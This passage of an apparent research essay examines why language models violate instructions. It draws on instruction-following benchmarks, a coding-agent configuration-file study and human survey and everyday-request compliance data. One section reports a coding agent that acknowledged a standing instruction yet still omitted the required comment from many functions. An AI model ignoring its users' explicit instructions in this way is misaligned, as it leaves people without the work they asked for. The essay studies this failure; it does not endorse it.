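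Other models' outputs can also get into a corpus by accident. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a base model relatively uncontaminated by them, and compares it to steel made before the first nuclear tests.

Base models now vary widely in how often they continue a question instead of answering it. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several of them 500 maths questions with no surrounding format and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output tried to answer. The Qwen2.5 models tried every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base tried least often, and Liu and colleagues call it a nearly pure base model. They suspect that Qwen's developers trained their models on questions joined to their answers. This fits the second view, since a model trained on answered questions should answer them, but the models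 differ in many other ways.

Instruction data in pretraining text also makes base models harder to use as evidence. An and colleagues did not know what was in their four models' training corpora. They argue that the models can't have seen much chat-formatted data, because the models failed so badly before tuning. But the models could have learned to pair instructions with responses from data in other formats, even if the chat format didn't trigger that behavior. As a check, An and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo-7B, and the response-tuned version won 37% of comparisons with the instruction-tuned one. The main result therefore doesn't seem to depend on hidden instruction data.

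In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a model on requests and answers from the start, instead of repairing a base model afterwards. They collected about 18 million templates from questions and requests that people had written, matched them to web documents, and turned each document into requests with answers taken mostly word for word from the text. With 23 billion tokens of training, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained only on these pairs beat one trained on the original documents in 73.6% of AlpacaEval comparisons. With 300 billion tokens, the figure was 63.6%.

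The second view roughly predicts this result, but the ordinary models in the study didn't fail in the way it describes. Given a prompt with the labels "Instruction:" and "Answer:", they also mostly produced reasonable-looking answers. Much of the gain may come from the better content of the new text, since the conversion drops page footers and other clutter, and a judge model removed weak pairs. The conversion also removes both human refusals and unanswered requests, so the study can't distinguish the second view from the first.

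### Silence and being ignored

Response tuning has the same problem. It makes cooperative answers more probable than what the base model would otherwise write, whether the model learned its non-answers from lists of searches or from people who ignored each other.

Two hypothetical forum threads open with the same request for a recipe. In the first, nobody replies, and the page moves on to the next thread. In the second, the person who was asked replies with a complaint about the new café in town. Only the second thread contains noncompliance, and only the second would change in D′. In both, however, the request is followed by unrelated text, so training on either thread makes a model slightly more likely to ignore the next request. How much of a base model's ignoring comes from human noncompliance therefore depends on how common the two kinds of thread are in web text.

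A wrong answer in the corpus may be deliberate. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, point out that good textbooks print mistaken solutions in order to explain the mistake. A base model that answers a multiple-choice question with "C" may be about to add that C is a common error. They argue that researchers can't treat such outputs as sincere attempts, and that studies of base models' reasoning errors often measure whether the model was answering at all. The same caution applies to studies of instruction violation, because a base model's wrong answer may imitate a writer's carelessness, imitate a deliberate mistake, or be a real error.

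The second view is weakest at explaining partial failures, which account for most complaints from users of tuned models. An and colleagues asked for exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned Llama wrote suitable questions, but put the keywords first and separated them with commas. It was plainly answering the request rather than continuing the text, but it still didn't follow the formatting instructions.

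## The view that violations are errors of execution

On the third view, most violations by tuned models are like the response-tuned Llama's misplaced keywords. The output is clearly an attempt at what the user wanted, but the model miscounts, misses one of many requirements, or fails to use information from much earlier in a long input.

Errors of execution would add little or nothing to the share of violations that models inherit from human noncompliance. If the view is right, models should fail most on instructions that are hard to carry out, often miss by a small margin, and do better when they reason more before answering.

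### Instructions that a program can check

Much of the evidence comes from tests in which a short program checks whether an output meets a requirement, called a constraint. If the constraint is to mention a certain word at least three times, the program counts the word and returns a pass or a fail. IFEval, a 2023 test of this kind, has 25 constraint templates and 541 prompts. Each prompt combines an ordinary task with one to three constraints.

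Models soon did well on those 25 templates and much worse on others. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a test that attaches 58 new constraints to 300 prompts from real chatbot users. One constraint requires two statements for every question. Both tests have a strict score, for the output exactly as written, and a loose score, which also passes an output that complies after the program removes its first or last line and some formatting. Under the loose score, an opening such as "Here is your recipe" need not count against the model.

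Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for passing checks on IFEval's constraints and 29 others that were not in IFBench. The scores rose to 92.2 and 45.9. A general reluctance copied from people should have hurt the original model on both tests. The gap between its two scores seems more likely to reflect which skills it had practised.

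This training also lowered the quality of responses. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. Many models write a good recipe but repeat words, while models trained on the checks tend to satisfy the constraint but write a worse recipe. On AlpacaEval's general instructions, the trained model scored 21.3, down from 33.5 before this training. Some violations are therefore compromises between two parts of an instruction that are hard to satisfy together.

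### Scores in 2026

IFEval is nearly solved, and the best models' IFBench scores are now too close together to be much use for ranking them. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, removed IFBench from its main index in June for this reason. Grok 4.3 has the highest score on the company's *IFBench Benchmark* page, 83.3%, so even the leading model fails about one time in six.

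| Test | What the score measures | Highest score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval | Checkable constraints, 25 types | Near 100% |
| IFBench | Checkable constraints, 58 newer types | 83.3% (Grok 4.3) |
| LIFT-Bench, constraints on single sections | Weighted share of constraints met | 96% (GPT-5.5) |
| LIFT-Bench, constraints on the whole response | Weighted share of constraints met | 84% (Kimi K3) |
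| ComplexIF, checkable | Tasks with every constraint met | 48.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| ComplexIF, judged by models | Tasks with every requirement met | 76.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) |

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reuses 54 of IFBench's 58 constraints. It places one to three of them in each conversation of four to ten user turns and checks only the final response. The average model met every constraint on 25.1% of tasks. Xu and colleagues also ran seven open models on IFBench, and these scored about half as well on ComplexIF. The mix of constraints may have been harder, since Xu and colleagues sampled the tasks to stop a few types from dominating. Longer conversations don't seem to be the cause, because the number of turns made no detectable difference within this range.

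They also discarded any task that a strong model couldn't solve at least once in eight tries. The remaining failures are therefore mostly on tasks that models can do but don't do reliably, at least for models as strong as those used for the filtering.

The other half of ComplexIF covers requirements such as keeping a persona or writing for a certain audience, with other models judging whether they are met. The tested models met 90.6% of these individual requirements, compared with 37.5% of the checkable constraints. Writers routinely keep up a tone but almost never need to put a keyword at an exact word position, so models may have been trained on fewer examples of keyword placement, or it may require more precision. Copied refusal doesn't explain the gap well, because in both cases the model is producing the text that the user wanted.

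*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on drafting documents from an outline. For example, one section might have to be in German and contain the word "tournament" three times. When each constraint applied to a single section, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. When constraints applied to the whole response, their scores fell to 65% and 71%, although these prompts contained far fewer constraints. This may be partly because a rule for a whole document can be broken in any paragraph. Some of these failures may also be grading errors, since another model judged whether some of the constraints were met and agreed only moderately with human annotators.

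### Twenty constraints at once

A model can be good at following each constraint and still fail many prompts that combine them. If it meets each constraint with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all n of them with probability pⁿ. At 98% per constraint, the chance of meeting 20 is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of the outputs contain at least one violation.

| Success per constraint | 5 constraints | 10 constraints | 20 constraints |
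| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

To comply fully with 95% of such 20-constraint prompts, a model would have to meet each constraint about 99.7% of the time.

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on prompts with one to 12 constraints, drawn from 36 types. GPT-5.5 did best, meeting every constraint on most prompts until there were seven. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half of prompts at three constraints or fewer.

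The rate per constraint also dropped as prompts got longer. Averaged over the models, it was close to

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

for k constraints, which gives about 41% at k = 8. The 98% in the calculation above therefore has to be the success rate with all 20 constraints in the prompt. A rate measured on one constraint at a time would be too optimistic.

Many of the failures Vasileva recorded were near misses. Each check gave partial credit as well as a pass or fail, so a 48-word essay scored 0.96 when the target was 50 words. On constraints that apply throughout a response, such as using only words within a set length range, the partial score was about 50 percentage points higher than the pass rate. On including a required word, where there is little room for a near miss, the difference was only 2 points. A model that had copied a refusal or an inattentive writer would be less likely to come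 so close.

Reasoning before answering also helped. When Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 27B, its pass rate was 37.6% with reasoning and 22.3% without. However, some training for reasoning lowers adherence. Asking for a plan first made no consistent difference in Vasileva's tests, and having GPT-5.5 check and revise its own output added only 3.7 percentage points.

### Where independence fails

If failures aren't independent, the share of outputs that meet all 20 constraints could be anywhere from 60% to 98%, rather than 67%. With a 2% failure rate for each constraint, it would be 60% if no two failures fell in the same output and 98% if all the failures fell in the same outputs.

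Vasileva found that most pairs of constraints failed almost independently. The average correlation was 0.067, where 1 means that two constraints always fail together. The exceptions were constraints that depend on the same feature of the text. A rule about the number of sentences and a rule about their first letters had a correlation of 0.50, because an output with the wrong number of sentences can break both. Rules about the sum of the numbers in a text and about how many different numbers it contains also tended to fail together.

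One slip can also break many rules at once. The models had to put their answers between two tags, which Gemini 3.1 Pro did only 47% of the time. When the tags were missing, the program checked the model's whole output, which could include its reasoning.

Averages over several models can be misleading too. Vasileva's models met 40.7% of constraints at k = 8, and 0.407⁸ is less than 0.1%, yet they met all eight constraints on 5.7% of prompts. This is partly because the average combines strong and weak models. If half the models met each constraint 70% of the time and half met it 10% of the time, the average would be 40%, but the stronger half would pass 5.8% of eight-constraint prompts, bringing the overall rate to 2.9%. The calculation has to be done separately for each model.

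Even then, the independence estimate can be far off. In ComplexIF, a model that met a single constraint 16% of the time passed about 5% of the tasks with three constraints, but would have passed only 0.4% if the constraints were independent. The average rate per constraint hardly changed with the number of constraints, so the failures must have clustered in particular tasks. Since the correlations in both studies are mostly positive, a model that really meets each of 20 constraints 98% of the time would probably meet all 20 more than 67% of the time.

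Failures also repeat when a model tries again. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt met every constraint. The extra attempts raised success rates by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent attempts would have added 51 to 54. Much of what looks like random error is therefore a stable weakness on certain prompts.

### A comment on every function

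Checkable constraints are often ones few users need, such as writing an essay without the letter "e". McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested an instruction closer to ordinary work. Programmers who use coding agents often keep a file of standing instructions in their project, which the agent reads at the start of each session. McMillan used such a file to tell Anthropic's agent Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". This instruction requires no counting and is hard to misunderstand. Without the file, the agent wrote the comment in none of 1,669 functions.

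The experiment covered 1,650 sessions and 16,050 functions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the main model. McMillan varied four features of the file, keeping the others fixed, and ran each condition 50 times across five coding tasks.

| What McMillan varied | Functions with the comment |
| --- | --- |
| File length, from 25 to 500 lines | 60.0% to 67.7% |
| Position of the instruction, from top to bottom | 61.8% to 67.7% |
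| Number of instruction files | 61.7% to 68.2% |
| A contradicting instruction, absent or present | 63.7% and 64.1% |
| Coding task | 45.1% to 84.4% |

None of the first four had a detectable effect, though the study could have missed differences of less than about six percentage points for position and number of files. The coding task mattered much more. 45.1% of functions had the comment when the agent restructured an existing sidebar, compared with 71.3% when it built a new dashboard of similar size.

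The odds of compliance also fell within a session, by an average of 5.6% with each further function. At that rate, an agent with an 80% chance of writing the comment on its first function would have a 64% chance on its fifteenth. The decline was uneven and differed between tasks, and McMillan noticed it only during the analysis. In sessions with at least one omission, the first omission typically came at the fourth function, and the agent still wrote the comment on 55% of the functions after it.

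The agent explicitly acknowledged the instruction in about a tenth of the sessions, and in those sessions it still left the comment out of 28% of the functions. It had read the rule and could follow it, so in these cases it ignored the instruction. These omissions fit the third view only if losing track of a rule counts as an error of execution.

They also don't show that longer inputs are harmless. Even 500 lines is short compared with what current models can read, and Xu and colleagues cite another benchmark, SEQUOR, in which accuracy fell over 50-turn conversations.

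### When common wording wins

The sidebar task was the only one in which the agent mainly changed existing code, and none of that code had the comment. The agent may have copied the style of the surrounding functions. McMillan lists existing patterns in a file as a possible influence but did not test it. If the agent did copy that style, the omissions came from a tendency to imitate nearby text, and the programmers who wrote that text had not disobeyed anyone.

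Memo Trap, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, isolates a similar failure. The prize was a 2022 contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. A typical prompt instructs the model to write a quotation that ends in the word "heavy" and then supplies the beginning, "Absence makes the heart grow". The model violates the instruction if it continues with "fonder" instead of "heavy".

Suppose the training text makes "fonder" 1,000 times as probable as "heavy" (an invented figure) after "Absence makes the heart grow". The instruction then has to raise the odds of "heavy" over "fonder" by a factor of more than 1,000 before greedy decoding will choose "heavy". A larger model may have learned the proverb more firmly, in which case the instruction has to raise those odds even more.

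This violation comes from the corpus, but it would not count toward the inherited share, because people who wrote "fonder" were quoting a proverb correctly and every copy of it would stay in D′. To remove the failure by editing the corpus, a developer would have to add text in which somebody asks for an altered quotation and gets one.

The same pull exists in less artificial tasks. *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability* (2025) asked models to write a sentence using four words, such as "apple", "place", "tree" and "pick", in the order given. Most models tended to use the order that makes a natural sentence, even after seeing an example that kept the required one. The tiramisu recipe without repeated words is difficult for a similar reason, since almost every recipe repeats "the".

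### Whether models forget as people do

People also drop items from long lists, so a defender of the first view can reply that a model missing one constraint in 50 is imitating a careful but fallible writer.

One could start by comparing people and models on the same prompts, but no human scores appear to exist for IFBench, ComplexIF, LIFT-Bench or Vasileva's test. *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (Kumar, 2026) reviews experiments in which people did a new task correctly on the first attempt after reading instructions. Those tasks had simple rules, such as giving a certain response to a certain stimulus, so the results don't show how well people would follow 12 constraints on one essay.

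*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) provides the best support for the reply. It compares models with human prospective memory, the ability to remember to do something later. Three models followed a formatting instruction 86% to 89% of the time, but only 67% to 72% of the time when the prompt also contained five maths problems. Compliance tended to fall most for instructions about how to end a response and barely fell for bans on certain words. People also find it harder to remember a delayed action when they are busy.

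With a more prominent instruction and a reminder at the end, compliance rose to between 90% and 100%. But that version of the prompt also left out the writing task that originally accompanied the instruction, so the models had less to do. Mittal also used only six prompts for each type of instruction, so the differences between types are uncertain.

Other evidence on whether models remember as people do is mixed. People who memorise a list of words recall the first and last ones best, and *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) found a similar pattern when models recalled facts from a prompt. But *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in every model tested, earlier information disrupted memory of later information more than later information disrupted memory of earlier information. People usually show the opposite pattern.

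An instruction's position seems to have little effect on whether models follow it. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent effect of an instruction's place in a list of ten, and Vasileva found almost none. In ComplexIF, models met constraints from the start of a conversation as often as recent ones. This is only weak evidence against the idea that models copy human forgetting, because people can also look back at a written list.

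The kinds of instruction that models miss would better distinguish the two explanations. If models copy people's lapses, they should skip what people skip, such as tedious steps and requests that seem pointless, and rarely fail at tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the words in a short sentence. They should also skip fewer instructions when the prompt suggests a careful writer, much as GPT-3 became more truthful when it answered as Professor Smith. If models instead make errors of execution, the errors should occur on tasks that are hard for the model to compute, including some that almost nobody gets wrong, and a hint about the writer should do little unless it also makes the model reason for longer.

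By this standard, the near misses on word counts look like errors of execution. McMillan's missing comments are harder to classify, because adding the same comment to 15 functions is easy for a model but is also the sort of chore a programmer forgets. It would help to give programmers the same instruction and record where they first omit the comment, especially if the programmers and the agent omitted it on different tasks.

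## How often people fail to do what they are asked

Psychologists have planted an instruction in a questionnaire and counted the respondents who didn't follow it, or counted those who showed signs of having stopped reading. Other researchers have filmed friends and relatives asking each other for small favours. The failure rates range from about 1% to more than 80%, largely because the studies asked people to do different things and counted failures differently.

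### How researchers detect careless responding

Each item in a questionnaire is an instruction to read something and answer it honestly. Ward and Meade (2023), in *Dealing with Careless Responding in Survey Data*, consider online surveys particularly prone to careless responding, where people answer without paying proper attention. Nobody can tell from a tick beside "agree" whether the person read the statement, so researchers have developed several ways to detect carelessness.

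An instructed item tells the respondent which answer to choose, so anyone who chooses a different one has not done what the item asked. Bowling, Huang and DeSimone (2025), in *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments*, give the example "For this item, please select slightly agree". A bogus item makes a statement that is false for everyone, such as "I work 14 months in a year", without telling the respondent how to answer. Researchers treat agreement as a sign that the respondent didn't read it.

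An instructional manipulation check, introduced in *Instructional manipulation checks* (Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko, 2009), is easier to miss because it resembles the questions around it in length and format, but its instructions tell the reader not to answer in the usual way. The paper's version seemed to ask which activities the respondent enjoyed. The instructions said to ignore the options and write "I read the instructions" on the page or, in the computer version, to click on the title, so people who ticked their favourite sports failed the check.

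Two other methods need no extra questions. One is to check for long runs of the same answer. Someone who strongly agrees with 20 statements in a row is probably not reading them, especially if some of the statements contradict each other. The other is to flag respondents who answer too quickly. A common cutoff is two seconds per item, or 40 seconds for a page of 20 items.

Only instructed items and instructional manipulation checks detect when people fail to follow a specific instruction. The other methods give indirect evidence, and they can flag careful people or miss careless ones. A person may sincerely give the same answer many times, while someone who clicks at random but takes long breaks will pass both the run test and the time test.

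### Many rates from the same people

In *The quality of data collected online*, Brühlmann, Petralito and colleagues (2020) applied several methods to the same 394 crowd workers, people who do small online tasks for pay. Each worker received $0.60 for a survey that took about ten minutes.

| What the method looked for | Workers flagged |
| --- | --- |
| One answer repeated through more than half of a 44-item personality test | 6.3% |
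| Inconsistent answers to items about the same trait | 16.0% |
| Answers that ran opposite to the group's average pattern | 18.8% |
| Failing a bogus item | 23.4% |
| Failing an instructed item | 24.4% |
| An inadequate written answer | 25.4% |
| Admitting to careless or rushed answers, or advising against using their data | 26.9% |
| At least one of these | 59.1% |

Of these, the written answer is the most like an instruction that people give language models. The survey asked workers to describe a bad experience with an online shop in complete sentences and at least 50 words. An answer counted as inadequate if it was off topic, too short, or scored badly on a combined measure of sentences and detail. IFEval also includes minimum lengths, and the best models now pass almost all of its constraints. People paid a few cents a minute probably fail this sort of instruction much more often than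 models do, though nearly all of them could write 50 words.

The bogus item and the instructed item flagged similar numbers of workers, but often different ones. Fifty-two people failed both, 44 failed only the instructed item, and 40 failed only the bogus item. To combine the evidence, Brühlmann and colleagues used latent profile analysis, which groups people with similar results across several measures. It placed 45.9% of the workers in a group the researchers describe as careless. Yet 47% of that group had followed the instructed item, and 45% had written an adequate answer.

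The 45.9% is therefore a share of people, whereas a violation rate is a share of directives. These measures differ even with only two checks. About 35% of the workers failed at least one, but the workers as a group failed only 24% of the checks. Brühlmann and colleagues also cite a longer study on the same platform with four checks, in which 73% of the participants failed at least one and about 18% failed all four. If every participant had the same chance of failing each check, and failures were independent, the 73% would imply a 28% chance of failing each check and only a 0.6% chance of failing all four. Human failures are thus concentrated in certain people, much as models' failures on ComplexIF were concentrated in certain tasks.

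The threshold for calling someone careless can change the rate even more. In a 2023 experiment, the polling company Gallup checked 6,178 members of commercial survey panels for 20 possible signs of carelessness and compared four rules for removing people from the data (Raynes and Marlar, *Data Quality Issues With Opt-In Panels*).

| Rule for removal | Respondents removed |
| --- | --- |
| Ten or more signs | 1.0% |
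| Six or more signs | 9.8% |
| Two or more signs | 43.6% |
| At least one of seven signs that Gallup considered most reliable | 45.9% |

The data don't show that any one of these rules is correct. The two strict rules brought Gallup's estimates slightly closer to known population figures, but they excluded nearly half the sample.

Compliance also depends on where an instruction appears. *Attention Check Items and Instructions in Online Surveys* (Shamon and Berning, 2020) reports on a survey of a German panel whose members earn rewards for taking part. One question asked for the monthly earnings of people in six jobs, and its introduction told respondents to enter 0 for the facility manager. About 69% of those who started the survey did not. In the same survey, only 6% to 7% failed a bogus item that read "I was born before 1920".

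The bogus item was one of the statements respondents had to rate, whereas the instruction about the facility manager was in an introduction they hardly needed, because the list of jobs with an empty box beside each one made the task clear. Later in the survey, respondents rated the pay of ten fictional people, and the instructions for the tenth told them to mark a particular answer. Between 80% and 83% failed to do this. Shamon and Berning suggest that after nine nearly identical tasks, people saw no reason to read the instructions again.

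An instructional manipulation check works because its instruction conflicts with the obvious way to do the task. The same kind of conflict makes models write "fonder" when the user asked for "heavy". The mechanism can't be quite the same, though, because a respondent can skip the introduction altogether, while a language model processes all the text in its prompt and can still give an instruction too little weight.

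### Students, employees and crowd workers

Some groups are more careless than others, even when the methods are similar. Bowling's 2016 talk slides, *Your Attention Please! Careless Responding as a Threat to Data Quality*, cite Meade and Craig's 2012 estimate that 10% to 12% of a student sample responded carelessly, and a 1992 study in which 53% of police recruits answered at least some items in a set of personality tests carelessly. The recruits may not be less careful than the students, because a single lapse was enough to put a recruit among the 53%. The 2025 review by Bowling and colleagues estimates that 5% to 15% of survey responses may be notably careless, and that far more may be careless for part of a survey.

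Surveys about people's own work give similar figures. *Extent, correlates, and consequences of careless and inattentive responding* analysed three surveys that certification bodies used to find out what an occupation involves. Depending on the occupation and the detection method, 9% to 33% of respondents answered carelessly. Their answers did not change the outlines of the certification exams, so a substantial failure rate can sometimes have little practical effect.

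*Why don't we care more about carelessness?* (2020) found some evidence of carelessness in over a third of participants in its first study and nearly a quarter in its second. In the third study, which measured a different kind of noncompliance, nearly two thirds of those who signed up did not meet the requirements listed in the advertisement. That figure is a poor estimate of how many people who saw the advertisement disregarded it, because the sample did not include anyone who read the requirements and stayed away.

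Brühlmann and colleagues offer several reasons why their 45.9% is so much higher than the 2% to 11% that similar analyses had found in student and mixed online samples. Their participants worked for money and had only passed a short entry exam, and the study used many detection methods, which could also have produced more false alarms. But in all three experiments in *Attentive Turkers* (2016), workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were more attentive to instructions than college participants. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that the workers learn from experience. If they are learning to recognise attention checks, they may be no better at following ordinary instructions.

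Failure rates also vary with the setting among similar people. Oppenheimer and colleagues gave their check on paper to three groups, mostly Stanford students. Among students considering a degree in psychology, whom the researchers expected to take the survey seriously, 17.5% failed. Among participants with no such plans, 28.7% failed when unsupervised and 14.0% failed when a supervisor was present. The supervised group had only 57 members, eight of whom failed, but the difference was statistically significant. When the researchers gave the computer version to 213 participants from New York University, 46% failed.

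Bowling and colleagues recommend supervised sessions and shorter questionnaires because people get tired and distracted. McMillan's coding agent also became less compliant as a session went on. But a model doesn't get tired, so its decline must have another cause, such as the growing amount of recent code without the required comment.

### Inattention and refusal

Someone who fails an instructed item may have overlooked the instruction, misunderstood it or decided not to obey it. Oppenheimer and colleagues separated inability from inattention in their second experiment by making the 50 of 144 participants who failed the check repeat it until they passed.

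| After attempt | Participants still failing | Share of all 144 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | 34.7% |
| 2 | 15 | 10.4% |
| 3 | 6 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% |

Most people could therefore follow the instruction once they had a reason to look for it. Their attention also carried over to other questions. In the first experiment, which didn't make people retry the check, those who failed it would pay about the same for a soda whether it came from a fancy resort or a run-down grocery store. In the second, which did, those who failed at first offered $3.23 for the resort's soda and $2.13 for the grocery store's, much like everyone else. They had evidently begun to notice the few words that differed between the two versions of the question.

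Vasileva's models gained less from five attempts, but the comparison is loose because the human participants knew they had failed, while the models were answering the same prompt again. Still, a failure that disappears when someone says "try again" is more likely to come from inattention than from lack of skill, and researchers could run the same test on models.

Some survey respondents read an instruction and choose not to follow it. Silber's *The Issue of Noncompliance in Attention Check Questions* reports that most people passed an attention check, but 61% of those who failed seem to have done so deliberately. Some respondents found such checks controlling or annoying. The usual scoring counts everyone who fails as inattentive, so if deliberate failure is common, many of those people were actually refusing.

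More of Silber's respondents passed when the survey gave an understandable reason for the check. But in Shamon and Berning's survey, 69% failed to follow the instruction about the facility manager whether or not they were given a reason. This is probably because the reason was in the same introduction as the instruction, so anyone who skipped the introduction missed both.

Asking people to promise to pay attention doesn't seem to help much either. Gallup randomly divided 6,178 respondents into three groups of about 2,000. Before starting, one group had to agree to answer honestly, one had to agree to pay attention, and one made no commitment. Neither commitment significantly reduced careless responding overall, on any of the 20 signs of it, or in any of the six panels. Claude Code also didn't always follow McMillan's instruction after acknowledging it.

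Bowling and colleagues consider incentives the most promising form of prevention. These include rewards for careful respondents and warnings that researchers will monitor attention or penalise carelessness. In its request for attention, Gallup told people that statistical methods would be used to check their answers, but it didn't threaten any consequences. That may be why the request failed, or people may have learned that they can agree to such statements without consequence.

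### Small favours at home

Surveys are an unusual setting, because people get instructions from a stranger on a screen and have little reason to care about the result. *Shared cross-cultural principles underlie human prosocial behavior at the smallest scale* (Rossi, Dingemanse and colleagues, 2023) studied requests between people who know each other, using about 41 hours of video of 363 people cooking, eating, doing housework or talking. Between them, the participants spoke eight languages: Cha'palaa in Ecuador, English, Italian, Lao, Murrinhpatha in northern Australia, Polish, Russian and Siwu in Ghana.

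The researchers looked for moments when one person signalled a need for immediate help and another could respond. They found 1,100, or one every 2.3 minutes. A typical case was someone asking for a knife in the kitchen. They also counted wordless signals, such as visibly struggling to reach a light switch, so not every event was a directive in the ordinary sense.

They classified 950 final outcomes in three categories:

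| Outcome | Events | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The other person helped | 752 | 79% |
| The other person signalled that they would not or could not help | 90 | 9% |
| The other person did neither | 108 | 11% |

By this count, people failed to help 21% of the time. The table leaves out 150 other events. Five ended with a request for clarification and 64 in some other way, such as passing the job to a third person. The rest presumably had no outcome the researchers could classify from the video. The failure rate would have been 18% if all 150 had counted as help and 32% if none had.

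The 21% is also a rate per event rather than per request. If the first request failed because the other person wasn't listening or didn't understand, the speaker could ask again, and only the final response counted. The share of first requests that failed must have been higher. In this respect, the 21% is more like a model's failure rate after several attempts than its failure rate on the first.

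Observers also don't always agree on what counts as compliance. When other members of the team independently classified some of the English cases, they agreed on the type of response only about 66% of the time. The researchers then narrowed the definitions and classified every response again. They had no category for attempts that went wrong, such as bringing the wrong knife, which make up most of the failures counted in tests like IFBench.

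Compliance varied little between languages. The main exception was Murrinhpatha, whose speakers had about three times the average odds of ignoring a request. One member of the team has speculated that ignoring requests may be a culturally accepted way to deal with persistent demands for goods and services. Rejection rates did not differ significantly between languages, and relatives were no more helpful than friends, neighbours or co-workers.

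Of the 75 rejections that the researchers could classify as spoken or silent, 73 were spoken, while most people in most of the languages complied without speaking. A transcript would therefore preserve nearly all the rejections but much less of the compliance. English and Italian speakers were more likely than average to say something when they complied. This may be because they often phrase requests as questions, such as "Can you bring me a knife?", which prompt a spoken answer like "sure".

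People rarely said no outright. In 57 of the 90 rejections (63%), they gave only a reason, such as "I'm busy". In ten they said "no" and gave a reason, and in six they said only "no". In the remaining 17, they did something else, such as turning away or telling the other person to get their own knife. People who complied almost never explained why. Rossi and colleagues see this as evidence that people expect each other to help with small things, so only a failure to help needs an explanation.

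The requests in this study were very easy to satisfy. They took little effort, could be met immediately, and were made between people who would meet again. Rossi and colleagues left out events involving children and institutional interactions, such as work meetings. People also chose what to ask for, and they probably seldom asked for things they expected the other person to refuse. Orders can be much harder to obey. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, for example, they seemed to require hurting a stranger.

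### Choosing a human rate to compare with a model

No single human noncompliance rate can serve as a standard for models. McMillan's agent left the required comment out of about 36% of functions. That rate is higher than the 21% for favours at home and much lower than the 69% for the survey's facility manager instruction. Neither comparison shows whether a programmer would have done better, because people at home rarely asked for the same thing 15 times in a row, and most survey respondents may never have read the instruction.

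Averaging the human rates would be no more useful, because some are shares of people and others are shares of events. The survey rates also depend on thresholds that researchers chose for cleaning data, not for measuring obedience. The average would mostly reflect which kinds of study researchers have run.

Models could be copying people even if people have no single failure rate, because under the mixture formula a model that copied people perfectly would fail at different rates on different directives. A fair comparison would give people and models the same directives, score both with the same program and count failures per directive. It would also have to specify how motivated the people are, since the Stanford groups with a supervisor present failed half as often as those without one.

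## What written text records of compliance and refusal

People usually refuse aloud but often comply silently. A model trained on transcripts would therefore learn how often people talk about complying and refusing, which can be very different from how often they do either.

### From a kitchen to a transcript

In the videos that Rossi and colleagues studied, refusals were 90 of the 842 everyday requests that someone either fulfilled or refused, or 11%.

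The shares of compliance and refusal in a transcript depend on how often people speak when they comply or refuse. People spoke in 97% of refusals. Compliance was mostly silent, and the 35% used here for spoken compliance is an assumption.

| Outcome | Events | Answered in words | No spoken answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helped | 752 | 263 | 489 |
| Refused | 90 | 88 | 2 |
| Ignored | 108 | 0 | 108 |
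| All | 950 | 351 | 599 |

Refusals are now 88 of 351 spoken answers, or 25%. The general rule is easiest to write with odds:

recorded odds of refusal = true odds × (share of refusals put into words / share of compliance put into words)

Here the true odds are 90/752, or about 0.12. Multiplying by 0.97/0.35 gives about 0.33, which is one refusal for every three spoken agreements.

The English part of the same project provides a rough check on the 35%. In *Recruitment in English* (2020), Kendrick counted 143 responses that included a bodily action, such as passing the thing requested. Most of these were presumably compliance, and 74 of the 143 (52%) also included words. But Rossi and colleagues put English speakers' odds of answering in words at 2.54 times the average across languages, and dividing the English odds by that factor gives about 30%. Refusals would be 28% of spoken answers if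 we used 30% in place of 35%, and 18% if we used 52%, which is still well above the true 11%.

Whether people answer a request aloud also varies with its wording. In Kendrick's recordings, people gave a spoken response to 69% of requests phrased as questions and 52% of those phrased as statements. Two equally helpful families could therefore leave different transcripts if one says "Could you pass the salt?" and the other says "I need the salt".

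A model that learned the frequencies in the table exactly would respond to a request with an agreement 28% of the time, a refusal 9% of the time, and something unrelated the remaining 63%. The unrelated responses would resemble those of base models that continue a request instead of answering it, but in 82% of the cases where people wrote something unrelated, they had silently done what was asked. Silent compliance can therefore teach a model not to answer. This effect would not count toward the inherited share, because D′, the imagined corpus in which people always comply, would leave every case of silent compliance unchanged.

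Fine-tuning could then make the distortion matter more. Hewitt and colleagues' response tuning seemed to make all kinds of answers more probable without changing their ranking. If that happened here, the model would stop writing unrelated text, and its refusals would rise from 9% of outputs to 25%. Its ratio of refusals to compliance would be more than twice that of the people it learned from.

Careless survey answers leave even less for a model to learn from, because each tick is stored as a number in a data file. Botched work also leaves a written record only if somebody writes about it, for example by describing a cake made with twice the sugar in the recipe.

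### Labelled conversations

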